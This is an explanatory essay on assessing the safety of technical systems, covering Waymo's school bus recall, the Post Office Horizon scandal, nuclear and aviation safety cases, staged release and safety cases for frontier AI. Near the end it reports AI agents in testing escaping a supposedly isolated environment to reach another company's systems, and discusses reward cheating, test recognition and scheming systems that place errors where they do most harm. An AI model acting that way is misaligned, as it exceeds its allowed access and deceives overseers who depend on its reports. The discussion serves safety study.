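Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the recall covered an update Waymo had already installed. When Waymo announced the recall, it considered its repairs sufficient and refused the school district's request to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district replied that violations had continued after the updates, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

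The January case shows how the service could still fail. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did. It then sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The system depended on the worker to judge the signals correctly, and the NTSB has not yet determined why the worker got them wrong.

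Nobody was hurt, and Waymo's chief safety officer said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, so human drivers set a low standard there. But comparing the two groups requires knowing how many stopped buses each encountered. Nineteen violations in 200 encounters would be a failure rate of nearly one in ten, and 19 in 20,000 would be about one in 1,000. Waymo's favourable crash rates do not show whether its cars are safer around school buses, because none of these violations counts as a crash.

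The NTSB's investigation was still open in March 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. He also judged that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

### AI agents outside their test environment

In August 2026, OpenAI and METR published reports on a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached another company's systems. The developers had wrongly assumed that the test environment was isolated and that the agents could not reach those systems.

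### Horizon and the presumption about computers

In the Post Office scandal, the law contained the false assumption. From 1999 the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon in its branches across the United Kingdom. When Horizon showed shortfalls, the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran the branches, for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports the public inquiry's estimate that courts convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015.

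Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's records in a criminal trial in England and Wales to prove that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office was among those who wanted the rule removed. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended its repeal in 1997. Since the repeal took effect, courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not.

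Subpostmasters taken to court had little chance of finding evidence of faults in the Post Office's Horizon system. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* explains that they could not readily observe the effects of the faults, and that the Post Office controlled the system.

The presumption also equates a system's general reliability with its correctness on one occasion. Suppose 10,000 branches use an accounting system that gets 9,999 of every 10,000 monthly accounts right. Over a year, it will produce 120,000 accounts, 12 of them wrong. If all 12 errors look like missing money, and 12 subpostmasters steal in the same year, half of the apparent thefts are software errors. A court sees only the cases in which money seems to be missing, so the system's 99.99 per cent accuracy across all accounts does not apply to those cases. People went to prison because of this mistake,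 which is another instance of the reference class problem.

The prosecutions may also have made Horizon look more reliable than it was. If the Post Office treated a false shortfall as a theft, it recorded a crime instead of a software failure. A conviction would then seem to confirm that the accounts were right, and the next court would have less reason to doubt them.

In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser concluded in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case brought by subpostmasters, that software errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. This possibility was damaging even without proof that errors had caused every shortfall, because a criminal court must be sure of a defendant's guilt. Parliament later passed a law to quash convictions, and The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that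 611 had been quashed under it.

The presumption was not the only cause. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. The inquiry's chairman found that some senior people at the Post Office had known that Horizon could make errors. Even if section 69 had still been in force, a dishonest prosecutor could have told the court that the computer was working, but somebody would have had to make that claim, and the defence could have questioned it.

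Ministers asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 but have not abolished it. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In the March debate, peers welcomed the government's willingness to change court procedure but complained that its plan would leave the presumption in place (Parallel Parliament). Baroness Kidron asked how defendants could show that a computer was wrong without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence.

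On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, a group of judges and lawyers, approved draft procedural rules on computer evidence, on which ministers would consult the peers. According to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members noted "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove in every case that a computer was working. This is a fair worry, since one fraud trial may involve thousands of digital documents, most of them undisputed. It is a weaker reason for presuming that disputed accounts are right, particularly when only the prosecutor can inspect the software.

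The same dispute has arisen over an older Post Office program called Capture. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office was opposing appeals by people convicted while using it. The company's chairman argued that it was unclear how far those convictions had relied on Capture, and that other evidence might support them. The government's advisory board on compensation rejected his argument in June 2026.

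### Hindsight, missing successes and dramatic events

Before the Tempe crash, the software's treatment of pedestrians away from crossings was one of many simplifications in the program, and an engineer with time to remove ten of them would have had to guess which ten mattered. It looks like an obvious omission now because investigators know what happened. It is fairer to judge Uber by whether it had a reasonable way of looking for dangers, and the NTSB found its procedures inadequate. Fortune reports that the unit testing the cars had neither a separate safety division nor a formal safety plan, faults that anyone could have seen before the crash.

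Accident reports also tend to leave out the occasions when people coped. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft faced the same malfunction and landed safely. Counting that flight, two of three crews failed to regain control, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 99 per cent for the share of crews who would fail. The crashes were enough to refute the assumption that crews could be relied on to respond as Boeing expected, but three flights are too few for a useful estimate of how often crews would fail.

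Finally, new technology and sudden deaths attract investigators. More than 6,000 pedestrians died on American roads in 2018, and very few of their deaths led to a federal investigation like the one in Tempe. Someone who learned about road danger only from such reports would worry too much about experimental cars and too little about ordinary ones. Less visible failures can go unexamined for much longer. Horizon's errors appeared as missing money in the accounts of one branch at a time, and the public inquiry did not begin hearings until 2021, more than 20 years after the first prosecutions.

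## Combining the evidence: safety cases, staged release and legal standards

Regulators usually have to decide whether a new system may operate before it has had any accidents to investigate. They may have a proof, some test results, the record of a similar system and the opinions of the engineers who built it, but none of these is enough alone. In several dangerous industries, regulators require the developer or operator to combine this evidence in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

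A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. The claim might be that a lift will not fall if its cable breaks, and the evidence might be a test in which the emergency brake held the car. The argument explains why the test supports the claim, for instance by pointing out that the car carried its maximum load. Writing this down lets a critic ask whether a brake that held when new will still hold after 20 years. In a large case, engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence.

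### The protection software at Sizewell B

*Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) reports that the Sizewell B reactor's software-based primary protection system and its simpler, hardwired secondary system could fail together on no more than one demand in ten million. The claims for each system changed during licensing in the early 1990s.

| | Primary system (software) | Secondary system (hardwired) | Both, if they fail independently |
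|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Claim finally accepted | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) explains the change. The evidence for the software included the quality of the production process, tests and extensive code analysis. Nuclear experts could not agree that this evidence supported a failure probability of one in 10,000 with enough confidence. They then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 would be adequate, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the secondary system. The regulators accepted that figure.

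The safety case was useful here because it showed how much the plant depended on the disputed number and what could make up for a weaker one. It also created a temptation to overrate the backup, since people who need a total of one in ten million want to believe that the backup is ten times better than they thought. Littlewood considered the regulators honest and extremely competent, but a better reason to trust the software figure is that engineers later ran many realistic tests, which supported one in 1,000 with high confidence. Those tests did not establish that the two systems fail independently.

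By 2007 nobody had reported a software failure at the plant, according to Littlewood. This record adds little to the evidence from the tests if the system seldom has to act. With one demand a year, 12 years without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the software fails on fewer than about 22 per cent of demands.

### What to do with the remaining doubt

Nobody at Sizewell B stated how confident the regulators were in either figure or how confident they needed to be. Littlewood thought the regulators had reasoned informally that because they had some confidence in one in 10,000, they could claim one in 1,000 and treat it as true.

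Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues examined when such reasoning is justified. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and has no idea how bad it is otherwise. In the worst case, it would then fail every time. Her probability of a failure on the next demand could therefore be as high as

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

She hoped to claim one in 1,000 but can justify only one in 100. To justify one in 1,000 as a cautious figure, she would need to be about 99.91 per cent confident in a claim of one in 10,000. She would need less confidence if she had evidence that the system cannot fail every time.

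A study group set up after the licensing discussed a rule that assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", to match the British rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators did not adopt it, but their 2006 principles required a team independent of the suppliers to check the finished software and how engineers had produced it.

### Two arguments for one claim

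Some standards recommend supporting a claim with two different arguments, such as one from testing and one from proof. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being unsound, and the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25 per cent. But the proof and the tests may rely on the same specification. If a mistake in that specification accounts for two of the five percentage points in each argument, the chance that both are unsound is just over 2 per cent, about eight times as high as if they were independent.

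Littlewood and a colleague studied a simplified mathematical model of such a case and found that more evidence does not always make a safety case stronger. With one set of starting beliefs, more than 17,000 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the software from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent, because so many successes made it more likely that the test oracle was missing failures. In other cases, adding a second argument that was good by itself lowered confidence in the claim. Littlewood was not sure how often this would happen in practice, and other plausible starting beliefs gave a respectable gain in confidence.

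### The Nimrod Review

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before, that should have identified this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated, found in the Nimrod Review (2009) that the people preparing the case had treated it as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe after the type had flown for some 30 years.

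Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases in general. Many were long and obscure, and consultants wrote them with little help from the people who flew or maintained the aircraft. A document like this can be worse than none, because managers who see a thick file may stop worrying about the danger.

One reply is that the Nimrod's safety case was a bad one and good ones are possible. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter, have operators contribute more, and call them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming that the system is safe. Leveson argued in 2011 that the problem lies in the task itself, because people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She preferred to have engineers look for ways it could cause harm.

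Defenders of safety cases have adopted part of her advice. In Assurance 2.0, a method discussed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the people writing a case also record "defeaters", reasons why an argument may be wrong. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives examples about small drones. One bad argument is that all of a drone's parts must work because it has flown successfully before, which is very close to the mistake about the Nimrod. Another is that a drone must be safe because it has a collision avoidance system, which ignores dangers such as the weather.

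A team under pressure can fill in a list of defeaters as carelessly as any other form. Independent reviewers with time to examine the case and authority to reject it would probably protect against this better than a new format. Neither side has much evidence comparing accident rates with and without safety cases, so the dispute rests mainly on individual accidents and on what people know about bias.

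### Inevitable doubt

Even a careful safety case may be wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) point out that regulators sometimes approve systems that prove far more dangerous than the analysis indicated, such as the 737 MAX. They argue that any risk estimate for a new system should include the chance of such a mistake.

Let q_L be the accident probability that the safety case claims, p_L the chance that the claim is true, and q_H the highest accident probability the system could have if it is false. Then

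P(accident on the next flight) ≤ p_L q_L + (1 − p_L) q_H.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example. Suppose that 90 per cent of newly approved airliner designs have an accident risk of at most one in ten million per flight, and the other 10 per cent have a risk of one in 100. A passenger on a new design, who cannot tell which kind it is, accepts a risk of up to

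0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or one in 1,000. This is 10,000 times the risk that the regulators approved, and nearly all of it comes from the bad designs. Improving the good designs to one in a billion would make no noticeable difference, while halving the share of bad designs would halve the passenger's risk.

These percentages are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on how unsafe the bad designs are. The 737 MAX crashed twice in several hundred thousand flights, a terrible record for an airliner but far better than one crash in 100. If the bad designs crashed once in 200,000 flights, the passenger's risk would be about one in 1.7 million. Some approved systems have been much worse. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) mentions early Space Shuttle software that had a one in 67 chance per flight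 of failing to start, and the first control system of Ariane 5, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

The same reasoning applies outside engineering. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) considers arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the world. Suppose only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion. The risk would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, were below 0.15 per cent, and nobody has a good way to estimate that chance.

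Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest that regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. This would be more useful than making the original claims more precise. It is easiest in industries with many similar systems and hardest for new technologies, where safety claims are most in doubt.

### How safe flights reduce the risk

Each flight without an accident makes it less likely that the design is one of the bad ones. A design that crashes once in 100 flights has only about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000 flights safely, so the passenger can practically rule it out after that many. For a cautious assessor, the least favourable possibility is then a design that crashes about once in 1,000 flights, because it may well have survived so far and is still dangerous.

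Conservative Bayesian inference takes account of this shift. The table applies it to Strigini's example and adds a back-up argument for a more modest claim, which holds even if the main claim is wrong. For example, the manufacturer might show that pilots can nearly always land the aircraft after the flight computer fails, so the aircraft's accident risk is at most one in 10,000 whatever the software does.

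| Flights without an accident | Highest justified risk on the next flight | The same, with a back-up claim of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 7 million |

The back-up argument cuts the estimated risk of the first flight by a factor of 100, but it no longer helps after 10,000 safe flights, because the record then justifies an equally strong claim. This early benefit explains why regulators like safety cases to include material that would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. The back-up claim can also be wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it is false when the main claim is false, and the risk when both are false is one in 100, the first flight has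 a risk of about one in 50,000 instead of one in 100,000.

The risk falls slowly towards the original claim of one in ten million but never reaches it. In an example from the 2024 paper, an assessor starts with 80 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. She needs about 1,000 demands without an accident before she can put the risk at one in 10,000, which is ten times the rate claimed for this system.

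### Staged release

The high risk of the first flights is a reason to begin with few of them. Suppose an airline buys a new design from Strigini's example and makes 1,000 flights at once. If the design is bad, about ten will crash, so the average over good and bad designs is about one crash. If the airline instead makes the flights one at a time and grounds the aircraft after the first accident, there will be at most one crash, with a probability of about 10 per cent, so the average falls by a factor of ten.

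Companies commonly introduce new systems gradually, but Bishop and colleagues note in their talk that, surprisingly, formal certification does not include this practice. They would like regulators to use gradual introduction deliberately. In their 2021 paper, they calculate how much future operation an initial period of safe operation can justify if an assessor has some confidence that the system contains no dangerous design faults.

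If that confidence is 90 per cent, a period without a mishap justifies about 94 per cent confidence that the next period, five times as long, will be free of mishaps. A company that runs a fixed fleet for two months without a mishap could therefore be fairly confident about the next ten months. This is a much weaker claim than saying the accident rate will always be extremely low, but it is often enough to decide whether to continue.

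This confidence lasts for less time when the fleet is growing, because more vehicles will be operating. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, a year without a mishap supports confidence for only about the next year and a half. If the factory doubles its production after five years, the period drops from 7.2 years to 5.8. With a prior confidence of 50 per cent instead of 90, a year without a mishap in a steadily growing fleet supports confidence for only about the next five weeks.

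The calculation is most convincing for a vehicle such as a mine truck, which does a limited job in a protected area. Few people could justify 90 per cent confidence that a driverless car for ordinary streets has no dangerous faults, although a version of the method allows for a small accident rate. The calculation also assumes that the vehicles keep doing the same kind of work. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) notes that Ariane 4 had 113 successful launches, but its software failed when reused in Ariane 5.

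Staged release can also reveal failures that no test was designed to find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting a limited number of staff use a model trained for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. OpenAI is judging its own repairs, but the discovery of these failures is good evidence that the limited release was worthwhile.

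Staged release works only if people notice trouble early and can stop in time. To help them notice it, engineers can add safety performance indicators to a safety case. These are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. If the case claims that a car always keeps at least two metres from cyclists, they can count the times it comes closer. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) identifies two weaknesses. A warning may come too late for staff to respond before someone gets hurt, and restricting the system's operation may not be enough to prevent the loss.

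### Why aviation rules prescribe a process

Aviation regulators accept evidence about how software was developed because testing cannot demonstrate that it meets their limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets more objectives as the possible consequences of failure become more serious, from 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects to 71 for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Developers must, for example, trace each requirement to the code and, for the most critical software, test whether each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

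The US Federal Aviation Administration also requires a safety assessment of each aircraft's systems. *System Safety Assessments*, a rule the FAA issued in August 2024, standardised the criteria for these assessments, including those for flight controls and engines. The software process supports part of the assessment but does not measure a failure rate.

Littlewood explains the reasoning behind the figure of one in a billion. If an aircraft is to have fewer than one accident in ten million hours, and about 100 critical systems can each cause one, each system must cause fewer than about one accident in a billion hours. He objects to believing that a system meets this figure because its developers followed a process. The earlier version of the standard, DO-178B, did not specify how confident anyone should be in one in a billion after meeting its objectives. A regulator once told Littlewood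 that he did believe the Airbus A320's flight control system was that reliable, but Littlewood thought that rigorous arguments would justify very little confidence in such a claim. Strigini agrees, and recalls Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned a requirement into a fact.

Supporters of the process can point to its results. Littlewood reports that very few airliner accidents have been attributed to software, and cites an estimate from operating experience of about one failure in ten million hours per system. This is an excellent record, but the failure rate is still 100 times higher than one in a billion hours, and the estimate was available only after the aircraft had flown for years.

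Another possible defence is that a strict process makes it likely that software has no dangerous faults, in which case it will never fail however long it runs. The evidence for this is mixed. Littlewood cites a British study that estimated 1.4 safety-critical faults per 1,000 lines of software in the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Software with that many faults can still be very reliable, but the estimate weakens the claim that a strict process eliminates them.

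Littlewood and Strigini are right that meeting the objectives does not establish the number. Requiring the process is still reasonable, because aviation has decades of experience with software produced this way and regulators monitor aircraft in service. This support is much weaker for machine learning. Developers obtain a trained model's behaviour by adjusting millions or billions of parameters to fit data, so they cannot trace each part of that behaviour to a requirement.

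Nuclear regulators also set numerical limits. *Affirmative safety* (2024) reports that American regulators require reactor designers to show an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years. At exactly that limit, 100 reactors would average one such accident a century. Designers can calculate the frequency because they know many of the components well, but the calculation needs the same allowance for unavoidable uncertainty as any other.

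### Standards for automated vehicles

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, an independent assessment and safety performance indicators. It lists topics that the case has to cover, along with common mistakes. This suits an open-ended domain because a developer has to explain what it did about unusual situations instead of passing a fixed test. The standard does not specify a number of test miles or an acceptable accident rate, so two companies can meet it with quite different levels of risk, and a buyer has to read the safety claim and decide whether it is good enough.

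Another standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise without any fault. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that they may come from performance limits, functions inadequate for their purpose, or foreseeable misuse. A camera that works as designed may be unable to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The way Uber's software in Tempe handled pedestrians away from crossings was another such hazard.

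Engineers who use ISO 21448 sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They try to make the known hazards safe and to find the unknown ones. A method devised by the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing roughly estimates how much remains to be found. If testers drive 100,000 miles and meet 20 kinds of situation exactly once, the chance that the next mile contains a new kind is about 20 in 100,000, or one in 5,000. The method estimates how often new kinds of situation will occur but not how dangerous they will be, and it applies only to the roads the testers drove.

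Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles intended both to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make British roads safer overall. Ministers said in 2025 that they planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

As with Waymo's ideal driver, nobody knows how many miles competent and careful people drive, so no company could show from crash totals alone that it meets this standard. The standard is easier to apply to a single act. British courts already ask whether a driver fell below what they would expect of a competent and careful one, and an investigator can ask the same about a car that drove past a school bus. The aim of making roads safer overall is easier to check with statistics. A regulator needs both tests, because a fleet could reduce total deaths while regularly doing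 something that no careful driver would.

### Accuracy and robustness in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of systems, from software that sorts job applications to safety components in machinery. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lives. Providers must state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in its instructions for use. This figure helps a buyer only if the provider measured it on an operational profile similar to the buyer's own. Providers must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.

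The Act does not set a figure for the appropriate level, which is sensible because a level that suits a spelling checker in a court office would not suit a machine that reads X-rays. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to define the duty more precisely, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems, partly because these standards were delayed. The duties will apply from December 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

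### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, have begun to borrow methods from nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

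The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the proposed safeguards. Developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating and would track whether models recognise tests. They would use partly trained models to attack the closed training environments and find gaps before a later model does. They would also keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, and a monitoring system could pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by staff or customers.

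By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to outsiders. The company relies mainly on containment and monitoring in the first stage, and more on the model's own behaviour in the later ones. This is a form of staged release, but the stages differ a great deal. A model that behaves well for months without internet access has had few chances to misuse the internet, so its record is only weak evidence of what it will do with access.

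A safety case needs a claim, such as that fewer than one training run in 1,000 will reach an outside system, and an explanation of why the safeguards support it. A list of safeguards is not enough. The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment, would defeat any argument that relied on isolation alone.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the September proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a safety standards body by early 2027.

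Researchers disagree about how strong a safety case developers can make now. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) held that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, which claim that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. These arguments are fairly easy to test, but they go out of date quickly because developers build new models to add capabilities. Once a model has the dangerous capability, its developer has to argue that safeguards will control the model or that the model will not use the capability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also includes the argument that a system is no worse than some baseline, which resembles comparing driverless cars with human drivers. However, the most novel capabilities may have no suitable baseline.

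*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) is more pessimistic. It examines part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which the main claim holds only if every smaller claim does. Confidence in the main claim therefore falls quickly as the number of smaller claims grows. With 20 independent claims, each 95 per cent certain, confidence in all of them is only 36 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident overall, an assessor would need to be about 99.7 per cent confident in each. The paper describes 95 per cent overall confidence as very hard to achieve, and possibly far below what people would accept for a high-risk system.

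One remedy is to make a claim that allows for some failures, for example that cyber misuse has less than a stated percentage chance of causing more than a certain amount of damage. Developers can also support a claim with several arguments, so that it still has support if one fails. Both are improvements, but someone still has to find evidence for the percentages, and there may be very little for a rare and novel disaster.

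*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) tries to build a safety case on reliability instead of correctness for an AI system that does safety research. It argues that some wrong answers are acceptable if no small number of them could cause an unacceptable outcome. This condition matters because the main danger the paper considers is scheming, where a system hides harmful aims from the people judging its work.

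Suppose such a system answers 10,000 questions and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If the ten errors are random, most will probably be on unimportant questions. A scheming system could instead make them on the ten questions where a wrong answer does the most harm. The error rate would be the same, but it would no longer indicate how much damage to expect. The sketch therefore depends on keeping the stakes of each answer low, which is possible for research that people check before using, but much harder for an agent that runs a company's computers.

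*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* compares two cases at opposite ends of this range. The first is a scheming agent that writes code for a company. Assessors can list many of the ways it might cause harm and find plausible protections, so a safety case seems achievable, at least at a modest level of confidence. The second is a future superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, where the stakes are extreme and nobody can list the dangers with any confidence. By the formula for inevitable doubt, a developer who was 90 per cent sure of its safety argument, and could not limit the harm if the argument was wrong, would have to accept up to a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Staged release could not reduce this chance if the first serious failure left no opportunity to recover.

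OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits on how far such systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. They left open how to enforce this. They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its own internal code. By contrast, at a British nuclear plant, a team independent of the supplier would have to check the software before the regulator relied on it.
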